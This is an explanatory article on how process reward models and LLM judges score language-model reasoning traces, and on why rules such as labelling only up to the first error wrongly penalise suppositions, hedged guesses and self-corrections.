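# How graders of AI reasoning mistake guesses and corrected errors for false claims, and what this does to training

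## How reasoning traces are produced and scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers a question. The working is called the *reasoning trace* (or, in many papers, the chain of thought), and the answer that follows is the *final response*. Developers train these models by sampling many outputs, scoring them with a program or another model, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may depend on the final response alone or on the trace as well. The trace is harder to score because it mixes results with guesses, checks and abandoned attempts.

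### The trace and the final response

Here is a very short trace on the question of whether 221 is a prime number:

1. "221 looks prime."
2. "It is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11."
3. "So it may well be prime."
4. "Wait, 13 × 17 = 221."
5. "So it is not prime."

The check in step 2 is correct but stops one prime too early. A complete check by division has to try every prime up to the square root of 221, which is a little under 15, so 13 remains, and step 4 tries it. The final response doesn't need these steps and could be a single line: 221 is 13 × 17, so it is not prime.

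Real traces are far longer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,236 of them from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The average trace had 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 16 sections, each a separate sub-task. The opening sections are mostly analysis of the problem, later ones contain more reflection and checking, and conclusions are concentrated near the end. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace alongside its final response for a question about a Fourier transform. The trace contains a definition, an attempted expansion, a return to a term in the question and a "Wait" before the result. The response defines the transform, applies an identity, substitutes and concludes.

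Training explains much of the difference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek based the reward for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output kept reasoning and answer inside their separate tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward, so training could reinforce any habit that made a correct answer more likely, even if it made the reasoning untidy. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the outputs grew longer. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* similarly reports that reinforcement learning taught the model o1 to correct its mistakes and to switch approach when one failed.

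The model writes the final response for the user, with the whole trace already in its input. When DeepSeek later trained the full R1, it scored helpfulness on the final summary only, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it scored harmlessness on both the summary and the trace.

Much of the exploration in reasoning traces is unproductive. Annotators for He and colleagues judged 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer. These figures probably overstate the waste, because the team screened for traces that were likely to contain errors and the models are now old. Newer work still finds a lot of repetition. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts "answer proposals", sentences that contain an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. There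 are about eight per trace, but about 87% of traces propose only one distinct answer, so most of the later proposals are re-checks. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, treats a little self-correction as healthy but a cluster of larger reversals late in the trace as worrying.

### Training on scored traces

The model in training is the *policy*. Reinforcement learning does not require a worked solution for the policy to imitate, only a score for whatever the policy writes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a form of it that later papers use widely, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes a group of G outputs. A verifier or reward model gives output i a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts that reward into an *advantage*:

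A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes the output's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. To limit the change, the algorithm clips large updates and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

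DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question to train R1-Zero. Suppose four are right and score 1, and the other twelve are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the sixteen is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87. If all sixteen are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

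The advantage therefore compares an output only with other outputs for the same question. Some teams, such as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *FAPO*, reward right answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses 1 and 0. Both schemes give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread removes the difference between them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. But dropping the division weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy solves only occasionally.

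In this basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage, so a wrong turn and the sentence that corrects it become either both more likely or both less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step-by-step scores. A model scores each step, the algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of every step that ends at or after that token. In the 221 trace, the score of step 3 would count towards the advantage of tokens in steps 1, 2 and 3, but not steps 4 and 5.

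### What does the scoring

A *verifier* is any program or model that judges whether an answer or its reasoning is correct. An *outcome verifier* compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns right or wrong. In mathematics, a short program can often do this if the policy puts its answer in an agreed place, such as a box. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code on test cases. In the 221 example, an outcome verifier would receive "not prime" and return 1, regardless of what the trace contained.

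A *process verifier* takes the question and the steps of the reasoning. A *step* is the text the verifier scores as one unit, which can be anything from a clause to a paragraph. Developers often split the trace into steps at blank lines. The verifier returns a verdict on each step or, in some designs, the position of the first wrong step. For the 221 trace, it would return five verdicts or one position.

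Many process verifiers are *process reward models* (PRMs), which developers train to give each step a numerical score. The best-known early example is from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labeled the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to and including the first wrong step, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The PRM learned to predict, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct, and the score of a whole solution was the product of these probabilities. One low probability therefore makes the whole score low. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the product is 0.08. Zou and colleagues instead took the mean in their tests of existing PRMs, which for the same five numbers is 0.78.

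*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output a number directly, from generative PRMs, which write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, usually after some reasoning. A generative PRM's score for a step is the probability of the word "correct". *ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative models in two formats, one with only the step verdicts and one with a rationale before each verdict, and adds an overall yes or no at the end.

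An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade text. The developer gives it instructions and the material to grade, which may be the response alone or the full trace, and a program extracts a verdict or a score from the text it produces. The judge can therefore serve as an outcome verifier or a process verifier without being trained for either role. Its accuracy depends partly on how the prompt is worded. When Khalifa and colleagues changed a few words, the judge's accuracy at checking steps moved by up to 3 or 4 points on F1, a combined measure with a maximum of 100. They also found that many outputs had no usable verdict, some because the judge had started to solve the problem itself.

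Most existing PRMs were trained on orderly solutions, and it is unclear whether they can score a trace well. Zou and colleagues ran a large PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and a Google model for 1,000 problems. The scores of the two models' traces overlapped heavily, while the scores of their final responses separated more clearly. This is only weak evidence that the PRM struggles with traces, since nobody knows how far apart the trace scores should be. A study by He and colleagues compared graders against human labels. The best grader they tried, GPT-4-turbo-128k, reached an F1 of 40.8 at finding the faulty sections of long traces. Graders have improved since early 2025, at least on short solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can locate the first wrong step,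 for a small PRM trained with only 3,200 outcome-labeled traces. That score is not comparable to the 40.8, because the solutions in ProcessBench come from models that do not produce long traces, as Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *OPV*.

### Why score the reasoning at all

Checking only the final answer takes little compute and is hard to fool. For its reasoning tasks, DeepSeek chose not to grade the steps that led to the answer. The first argument for grading them is that bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. A policy that guesses correctly earns the same reward as one that proves the result, and GRPO then makes guessing more likely.

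In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to check the reasoning behind models' correct answers to grade-school math problems, and counted how often at least one step was wrong. Among models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final-answer correctness, the lowest rate was 12.4%. The best method with step-level feedback lowered it to 3.8%. But even on problems this simple, the raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the 12.4% becomes 2.1%, and if one rater is enough, it becomes 22.8%.

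Later estimates vary even more. Ding and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flawed reasoning and found it in 20% to 40% of the correct-answer outputs from three models. When they trained another model with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share stayed near 30%. Wu and colleagues, whose verifier reads a summary of each trace, estimate a flawed share of 7.0% in a public dataset that had been checked only for correct final answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 50% to 69% for three small models, using its own automatic score.

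Models, tasks and graders differ between studies, and an automatic grader can be too strict or too lenient. Ding and colleagues noticed that several of the graders they tested flagged trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the automatic step checks caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked inside correct answers. Human readers and automatic graders have together provided strong evidence that some right answers rest on bad reasoning, but it is much less certain how many do.

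Scoring steps also shows where the error lies. For a trace of several thousand tokens, a single score at the end is a coarse signal, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) observes, and it doesn't distinguish sound early steps from the error that followed. When Lightman and colleagues had a PRM choose the best of many sampled solutions to competition problems, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time, well ahead of a reward model trained only on final answers. Their experiment did not test reinforcement learning, but Ding and colleagues did. When they gave flawed outputs with right answers the same negative reward as outputs with wrong answers, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended with clearly better competition scores.

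A trace's score depends on what the grader counts as a flaw. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prints the prompt for its LLM judge. The prompt lists random guessing among the flaws and instructs the judge to mark a solution as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is correct. The 221 trace reaches the right answer through valid arithmetic, but a reader who takes each sentence alone finds a false one in the first line, because 221 is not prime.

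An evaluator that scores a trace in this way can count a guess, or a mistake corrected later in the trace, as a false claim. If the reward depends on that score, training discourages the guess or the correction.

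## Which sentences in a reasoning trace are claims

The sentence "221 is prime" is false, but it isn't always a claim when it appears in a reasoning trace. As the last line of a trace, it is a false claim. After "suppose", it may be the start of a good proof, and in "is it true that 221 is prime?" it is part of a question. A grader that looks for false claims has to tell these uses apart, and most of the distinctions it needs are much older than language models.

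### Assertion

The German logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the act of putting that content forward as true. In *Negation* (1919), he calls the content a thought and uses a question to show that grasping a thought is different from judging it to be true. Someone who asks whether three is greater than five expresses a thought, and the listener has to grasp it to answer no, but neither of them has judged it to be true. In *Logic*, an unpublished fragment of 1897, Frege adds that we judge when we inwardly recognise a thought as true, and assert when we communicate that recognition.

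The same separation applies inside a sentence. Frege's example is the conditional that if the accused was in Rome at the time, he did not commit the murder. A person can accept this without knowing where the accused was or who the murderer is. The sentence expresses three thoughts, namely the two clauses and the conditional as a whole, but the speaker asserts only the conditional. A trace might likewise contain the line "If 221 were divisible by 3, its digits would add up to a multiple of 3." The line is true even though both clauses are false, since the digits add up to 5.

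An *assertion* in a reasoning trace is a statement that the text presents as true. Frege's definition mentions an inward recognition of truth, but graders don't need to settle whether a language model has anything of that kind, because a statement's wording and its place in the argument usually show whether the text presents it as true. A false claim is an assertion whose content is false. A trace can therefore contain many false statements without making a false claim, as long as it doesn't present them as true.

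### Supposition

A *supposition* is a statement that an author adopts for the sake of argument, without claiming that it is true. Mathematicians have long reasoned from suppositions, and in the 1930s the logicians Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski wrote formal rules for doing so, now known as natural deduction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction*, they wanted to justify techniques such as indirect proof and proof by cases, which rely on temporary assumptions.

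In natural deduction, an assumption opens a scope, a stretch of the proof in which any line may depend on that assumption. The author later *discharges* the assumption by closing the scope and drawing a conclusion that no longer depends on it. To prove "if p, then q", for example, the author assumes p, derives q and discharges p. The conclusion holds whether or not p is true. *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Gentzen wrote his proofs as trees, with the statement to be proved at the root and the assumptions at the leaves. A reader can therefore trace any line back to the assumptions it depends on. A reasoning trace has no such notation. The word "suppose" may open a scope, but often nothing marks where it closes, so the grader has to work that out from the content.

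Proof by contradiction shows what is at stake. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, use the opening of one such proof to illustrate suppositions in traces. It shows that no square number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and a full version could run as follows:

1. "Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that m² = 4n + 3 for some integers m and n."
2. "Then m² is odd, so m is odd, and m = 2k + 1 for some integer k."
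3. "So m² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4."
4. "But by line 1, m² leaves remainder 3."
5. "A number cannot leave both remainders, so no such m and n exist."

Line 1 is false, and line 4 repeats the falsehood. A grader that checks each line on its own would mark both as errors. But the proof is sound, and it depends on line 1 being false. Valid steps never lead from a true statement to a contradiction, so if line 1 were true, the proof could reach line 5 only through a mistake. Replacing line 1 with a true statement would leave nothing to refute.

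Frege uses indirect proof to show that false thoughts have a proper place in science, but he adds that we cannot infer anything from a false thought itself, only from a true thought that contains it, such as a conditional. On this reading, the author who writes line 3 asserts only that it follows from line 1. That assertion would be false if the author had expanded (2k + 1)² as 4k² + 2k + 1, and the grader should then mark the step as an error. Inside the scope of a supposition, a grader should check whether each line follows from the lines it depends on. Line 5 is outside the scope, so it has to be true without any supposition.

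Working through cases produces false suppositions even faster. If a problem has three mutually exclusive options and the model assumes each in turn, at least two of its suppositions are false, whether or not it makes a mistake.

### Hedges, retractions and standing claims

A *hedge* is wording that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "maybe" or "I think". Unlike a supposition, a hedged statement is still a claim that something is likely or possible. A writer can properly suppose something they know is false, but writing "221 is probably prime" after finding the factor 13 would mislead the reader.

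A hedged statement can be reasonable even when its content turns out to be false. In the 221 trace, the model writes "so it may well be prime" after ruling out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as factors. Those five checks would be enough to prove that a number below 169 (13²) is prime. Of the ten numbers from 169 to 221 that pass them, all but 169 and 221 are prime, so "may well be" was a fair reading of the evidence. Writing "is certainly prime" would have been a mistake for any of the ten, because the model had not yet tested 13.

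A *retraction* is a later passage that withdraws or replaces an earlier statement. In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin treated argument as a game with rules and a running record of each speaker's commitments. Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) describes two of the game's moves. With "No commitment S", a speaker takes the statement S off the record. With "Resolve S", a speaker challenges another who is committed to both S and its negation, and who must then give up one. Withdrawing a statement does not by itself deny it, so a model that writes "scrap that" has withdrawn a statement without replacing it.

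Retracting one statement can also retract others. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter predicts that the good skating weather will hold, because John says the almanac forecasts it. Olga questions the almanac, and Peter withdraws his appeal to it. Under the rule Krabbe proposes, this also withdraws the rest of Peter's argument, including his reliance on John, but the prediction stands because Peter can defend it in another way. If Olga then asks whether John is trustworthy, she is attacking a position Peter no longer holds, which Krabbe treats as a straw man fallacy. A grader that marks a withdrawn step as a false claim makes the same error.

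A *standing claim* is an assertion in a reasoning trace that is not withdrawn by the end. A reader can find these claims by keeping Hamblin's record while going through the trace. In the 221 example, step 1 adds to the record a hedged guess that 221 is prime. Step 2 adds a true assertion about five possible factors, and step 3 repeats the guess with better support. Step 4 adds 13 × 17 = 221, which conflicts with the guess. Step 5 adds the assertion that 221 is not prime, which removes the entries from steps 1 and 3. The standing claims are those in steps 2, 4 and 5, and all three are true.

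Hamblin's record and Krabbe's rules are for conversations between two parties, but a trace has one author. Krabbe is wary of frequent retractions because the other party can't build a case on statements that the speaker keeps withdrawing. This objection mostly doesn't apply while a model is still working towards an answer, because nobody else is building on its early steps. It applies in full to the final response, which a user will rely on.

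### Five hard cases

A model may state a guess and later use it as a premise. For example, it might write "143 is probably prime" and, twenty lines later, "since 143 is prime, it has exactly two divisors". 143 is 11 × 13 and has four divisors. The grader should place the error in the second sentence, which is a false standing claim because it has no hedge, and treat the first as a guess. Krabbe's distinction between assertions and mere concessions helps explain why. A speaker who only concedes a statement lets the other side argue from it and doesn't have to defend it, but an assertion carries a burden of proof. The word "since" marks the primality of 143 as an assertion, and the model wrote nothing between the two sentences to support it. If the guess had been right, the later sentence would have been true but still unsupported.

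The same judgment applies to working assumptions that the model never justifies. In one example from Lee and colleagues' annotation guide, the model assumes a value of around 3000 cm⁻¹ for a measured property of methane. Its answer can use that value if it says the value is assumed, but otherwise the model has asserted it.

Some "corrections" replace a right statement with a wrong one. A model writes "13 × 17 = 221", then "wait, that should be 231", and continues with 231. This is still a retraction, because a retraction only has to withdraw a statement, not improve on it. The right statement has been withdrawn and the wrong one is a false standing claim, so the trace earns no credit for having been right earlier. Krabbe holds that a speaker need not defend withdrawing a statement. The replacement, however, is a new assertion and does need a defence. Explicit corrections in Lee and colleagues'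 traces were right more often than the statements they replaced, but by no means always.

A model may also replace a mistake without writing "wait" or "that was wrong." In one trace in the annotation guide, the model counts the hydrogen atoms in a chemical equation as 6, with a question mark, and then recounts them as 2 + 2 = 4. A strict version of Hamblin's record would keep both numbers until someone forced a choice, which is too strict for a trace because there is no second speaker to force it. If the new value answers the same question as the old one and everything afterwards uses only the new value, the replacement counts as a retraction and the 6 is not a standing claim. If later steps use both values, both stand and the trace contradicts itself. Even when a silent replacement counts as a retraction, a reader cannot easily tell whether it is a correction or a copying slip.

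Sometimes a model writes "wait" and then changes nothing, as in "Wait, let me check: 13 × 17 = 130 + 91 = 221. Yes." The original statement still stands, now with better support, so this is not a retraction. If the model writes "wait, is that right?" and moves on without checking, the statement also stands, but how firmly depends on how the model uses it later. Models often re-check an answer without changing it, so a search for the word "wait" would count many of these re-checks as corrections.

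The last case is a branch that the model drops without refuting it: "Let's try option A. Then 2⁷ = 126, so... this is getting messy. Let's try option B." When the model moves on, it drops the supposition that A is correct and anything that followed only from that supposition. But 2⁷ = 126 did not depend on option A. The model asserted it and never retracted it, so it is a false standing claim (2⁷ is 128), although an idle one if the work on option B doesn't use it. A grader should record this error separately from errors that the answer depends on. The model also hasn't shown that A is wrong. That doesn't matter if it proves B independently, but if it concludes "so the answer must be B" only because it stopped working on A, its argument depends on a refutation that it never gave.

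### Labelling real traces

Such definitions help a grader only if different readers apply them the same way. *ReasoningFlow* is the best available test. Lee and colleagues cut each trace into short steps, usually a sentence or part of one, and draw arrows from earlier steps to later ones. They give each step one of eight labels and each arrow one of fourteen.

The scheme covers most of the distinctions above. Suppositions are labeled Assumption, which the guide defines as a premise that the text marks as not necessarily true and that sets a scope for the steps that depend on it. Assertions mostly fall under Fact, Reasoning, Restatement and Conclusion. A step counts as a Conclusion only if the model asserts it as a possible answer, outside the scope of any assumption. Planning covers sentences such as "let me calculate the numerator", and Reflection covers opinions about earlier steps.

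In *ReasoningFlow*, three kinds of arrow lead to a Reflection and record whether it affirms, doubts or rejects the earlier step. A separate "attack" arrow links a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, so the scheme can capture a replacement made without comment. The scheme sensibly has annotators label a sentence like "I think that 2¹⁰ is 1024" or "Wait, 2¹⁰ is 1024" by its content, ignoring the opening words, if removing the sentence would leave a gap in the solution. It has no label for a standing claim, but a program could identify standing claims by following the arrows to the end of the trace.

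To test agreement, four of the researchers labelled 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions, about 2,100 steps in all. Two people labelled each trace independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for the steps and 0.919 for the arrows. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable. These values are high for such a detailed scheme, but the annotators had designed it themselves and worked from steps that one of them had already marked out. The overall figure is also weak evidence of how well people agree on assumptions, which make up only 2.8% of steps in the larger dataset described below. Annotators most often disagreed about whether a step was Reasoning or something else. For instance, one read a sentence about using the midpoint formula as reasoning, and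 another read it as a plan.

Lee and colleagues then had Google's Gemini models label 1,260 traces, with nearly 248,000 steps, from five language models. The questions came from AIME 2024, a set of graduate-level science problems called GPQA-Diamond, and a collection of debate topics. The automatic labels reached an F1 of 0.865 for steps but only 0.646 for arrows when compared with the human labels. When a person instead corrected the automatic labels on 30 traces, the scores were 0.909 and 0.869, but this is an easier test because a corrector tends to leave debatable labels alone. The larger Gemini model repeatedly failed to respond for 289 traces, so a smaller one, with an F1 of 0.583 on arrows, did all the labelling for those. The automatic labels are therefore least accurate for arrows, which a grader would need most to recognise a retraction.

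Subject to that caution, the large dataset suggests how often traces contain suppositions that a careless grader could take for claims. Lee and colleagues count 161 proofs by contradiction (roughly one for every eight traces), in which a later step attacks an assumption. They also count 2,514 patterns of case-by-case search (roughly two per trace), in which one assumption leads to another. Together these patterns account for 41.9% of all assumptions. The rest include uncertain facts that the model adopts to proceed.

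The dataset also shows that a model's doubts carry information about which steps are likely to be wrong, so phrases like "I'm not sure" aren't just filler. For the three reasoning models, on the mathematics and science questions, 78.1% of the steps that the model affirmed were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it doubted and 45.6% of those it rejected. Because most of the doubted steps and nearly half of the rejected ones were correct, a grader can't safely treat either a doubt or a rejection as proof of an error.

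A language model also judged whether each step was correct. When Lee and colleagues checked 153 of the steps it flagged as errors, 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were errors to some degree and 19.6% were not errors. The model was given only the question and the earlier steps within two arrows of the one it was judging, so for a step deep inside a long supposition, it may not have been given the supposition itself.

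They also had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, relabel DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The order stayed the same, but the gap between affirmed and rejected steps shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 15. The direction of the result looks solid, but its size depends a good deal on which model labels the traces.

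## Why step-by-step verifiers reject solutions that correct themselves

A solution can contain a wrong step and still be sound at the end if the model later retracts that step. Many process verifiers reject such solutions. Rejecting sound reasoning is called a *false rejection*, and accepting unsound reasoning is called a *false acceptance*. Much of the problem comes from a labelling convention adopted when models wrote short solutions and rarely corrected themselves.

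### The first-error rule

The *first-error rule* is to label a solution only through its first wrong step, or to count every later step as wrong. Its best-known source is PRM800K, a set of human step labels published by Lightman and colleagues in 2023. For about 95% of the labels, people read a complete solution and stopped at the first step they marked negative. For the rest, collected early in the project, they judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued only from one they had accepted. PRM800K therefore has no labels for steps that follow a known mistake.

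Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped labeling at the first mistake so that the comparison with a reward model trained only on final answers would be fair. Labels beyond that point would have given the PRM an even greater information advantage. Recording the first mistake's position also takes little extra work, because a person checking a solution without an answer key has to look for that mistake anyway.

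*AutoPRM* (2024) defines a significant error as a step that is incorrect or that puts the right answer out of reach unless it is revised. The definition comes from a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, which is slightly older than PRM800K. Annotators look for the first significant error, and every later step gets the label "incorrect". This includes any step that revises the error, even though the definition allows for revision.

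For short solutions, the first-error rule spares annotators from having to label steps that follow logically from an earlier mistake. Suppose a model has to solve 5x = 2(3x − 7). It writes "5x = 6x − 7" and then "so x = 7". The first line is wrong because 2 × 7 is 14. The second line follows from the first but is false, since x is 14. An annotator could defend labeling the second line either correct or incorrect.

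The rule is still in use. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give it a mathematical form. Their PRM judges the whole text up to and including step t, and the label y_t is 1 if that text contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. It follows that

y_(t+1) ≥ y_t

so the label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A footnote limits the main analysis to reasoning without self-correction and leaves the other case to an appendix.

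*Contextual Drag* (2026) gives the same rule to an LLM judge. The judge reads a draft solution, including the thinking, and must stop and give its verdict as soon as it finds a fatal error. The prompt lists incorrect calculations as an example of a fatal error, and a judge that stops reading at one will not reach any later correction.

Even which step counts as the first error depends on the labeling convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) builds its labels with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in training, the LeanPRM verifier flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's answer key in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The different conventions could explain the rise, although the paper does not isolate the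 cause.

A strict rule need not penalize a step just for being a guess. One proof in *LeanPRM* opens with "As a first attempt, consider the candidate n = 1". The candidate cannot work, and step 4 contains both an admission of this and an attempt to prove the required bound anyway. The labels place the error at step 4, where the proof relies on the candidate, rather than at the opening guess.

### When the trace recovers

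Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, explain why the rule suited older models but doesn't suit reasoning models. Older models seldom corrected themselves, so the steps after a mistake were usually wrong too. A PRM only had to recognise whether a right step was followed by another right step or by a wrong one. Reasoning models also go from a wrong step back to a right one, and PRM800K has no labelled examples of that.

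One of their traces answers a question about which of five runners had the second highest average speed. At step 5 of 11, the model computes 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625 instead of 1.6, which drops a runner, Briana, from second place to third. In steps 6 and 7, it ranks the runners using the wrong figure. At step 8, it re-checks every speed but divides 2.5 by 4 instead of 4 by 2.5, and gets 0.625 again. At step 9, it notices the mistake, corrects the speed to 1.6 and puts Briana second. In the last two steps, it confirms this and gives the right answer.

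The first-error rule labels seven of the eleven steps (5 to 11) as wrong, including the correction and the right answer. Labels that account for a recovery, such as those Yang and colleagues propose, mark only steps 5 to 8 as wrong.

The rule can also identify the wrong step as the cause when the answer is wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a training reward that, for outputs with wrong answers, depends on the share of steps before the first incorrect one. If a 40-step trace has a slip at step 4, a correction at step 5, and the mistake that ruins the answer at step 35, the share is 3/40, or 0.075. Counting up to the mistake at step 35 would give 34/40, or 0.85.

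Longer solutions are more likely to contain an error. In Lee and colleagues' dataset, the model QwQ-32B takes an average of 456 steps per AIME problem. If one step in a hundred were wrong, independently of the others, only about 1% of traces of that length would be free of errors. A verifier that rejected every trace with an error would reject almost all of them, regardless of whether their final answers were correct.

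Jia and colleagues train their PRM on final answers alone, which creates a related problem. A solution with an error that is later corrected still contains an error by their definition, but it is labeled "no error" because its final answer is right. To test how much such labels harm training, they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones and kept the label. The PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for short solutions, but in long traces, far more than 20% of the solutions with right answers could contain an error.

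### From step scores to a verdict

A verifier may reject a self-corrected solution because it gives the correcting step a low score. Even if it correctly gives only the wrong step a low score, the solution can still fail because of how a program combines the step scores.

Take a five-step solution in which step 3 is wrong and step 4 corrects it. A good PRM might score the steps 0.90, 0.95, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.98. For comparison, take a solution that never recovers from the same mistake and scores 0.90, 0.95, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. Researchers have used at least four ways to turn such scores into one number:

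| Combination | Recovers | Does not recover | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | Jia and colleagues, for three of the PRMs they compare |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.01 | Lightman and colleagues |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.52 | Zou and colleagues |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.25 | Yang and colleagues |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the minimum and the product both reject the solution that recovers. Lightman and colleagues define the product as the probability that every step is correct, and 0.16 is a fair estimate of that. It is a mistake to read 0.16 as the probability that the solution is sound. In their tests, the product worked slightly better than the minimum, but they had trained the solution-writing model on orderly, line-by-line solutions.

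The minimum step score is the same for both solutions, so it can't distinguish a corrected error from one that makes the answer wrong. The mean differs, but it is high enough for both to pass. An error also barely lowers the mean in a long trace, where one score of 0.20 among 49 scores of 0.95 still gives 0.935. The product penalizes long solutions even when every step is correct, since fifty steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.08. The last step's score separates the two solutions most clearly here, but the verdict then depends on one score.

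None of these combinations helps if the PRM gives the correction a low score. For example, all four reject a solution whose steps score 0.90, 0.95, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A PRM that had perfectly learned Jia and colleagues' definition would produce scores much like these, because under that definition any text that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. Low scores after a correction may therefore mean that the training succeeded but the developer is using the PRM for a purpose its labels don't fit.

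### Testing verifiers on self-corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. One set was error-free at every step, and the other, the self-corrected set, contained wrong steps that the model later fixed. Three openly available PRMs judged whether each solution was correct, and the right verdict was always yes.

A separate test compared the PRMs' verdicts on individual steps with reference labels from OpenAI's o1 and human annotators for 800 solutions. Precision is the share of accepted steps that were correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepted.

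| PRM | Accuracy, error-free | Accuracy, self-corrected | Step precision | Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.634 | 0.972 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.936 | 0.351 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.863 | 0.376 |

All three PRMs did worse on the self-corrected set. Math-Shepherd wrongly rejected 21% of the error-free solutions and 73% of the self-corrected ones. At the step level, Math-Shepherd and Skywork each rejected more than 60% of the correct steps, which suggests that they often mark good steps down.

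Qwen's PRM has the opposite fault. It accepted nearly every correct step, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. Some of its success on the self-corrected set may come from this leniency, because every solution in the test should be accepted, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 1.00 on both sets.

Yang and colleagues don't report the size of the test's two sets or how they combined step scores into a verdict, so a reader can't tell how many rejections came from low scores for corrections and how many from the method of combining scores. Self-corrected solutions are probably longer, and some methods penalise length itself.

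The training labels can't explain everything either. Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd data, and it accepted 99.4% of the right steps, with a precision of 0.613. The released Math-Shepherd model accepted 37.6%, with a precision of 0.863. Both were trained on the same data, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the underlying model or the cut-off between right and wrong. A PRM that they trained on PRM800K was lenient too. It accepted 96.3% of the right steps, with a precision of 0.640. Its training data included no labelled steps after an error, and it apparently did not learn to treat such steps as wrong.

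The three released PRMs date from early 2025 or before, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on verifiers from 2026. Newer work, such as that of Jia and colleagues, reports results on ProcessBench. That benchmark tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a short solution, so a high score is not evidence that the verifier can follow a correction.

### Finding every error in a long trace

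DeltaBench, a benchmark made up of the 1,236 traces that He and colleagues annotated, does not use the first-error rule. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates checked every section of a trace for errors, so a sound section counts as sound even if it follows a faulty one. A verifier has to find all the faulty sections. Mathematics accounts for 562 of the traces and programming for 373, and the rest cover science and general reasoning.

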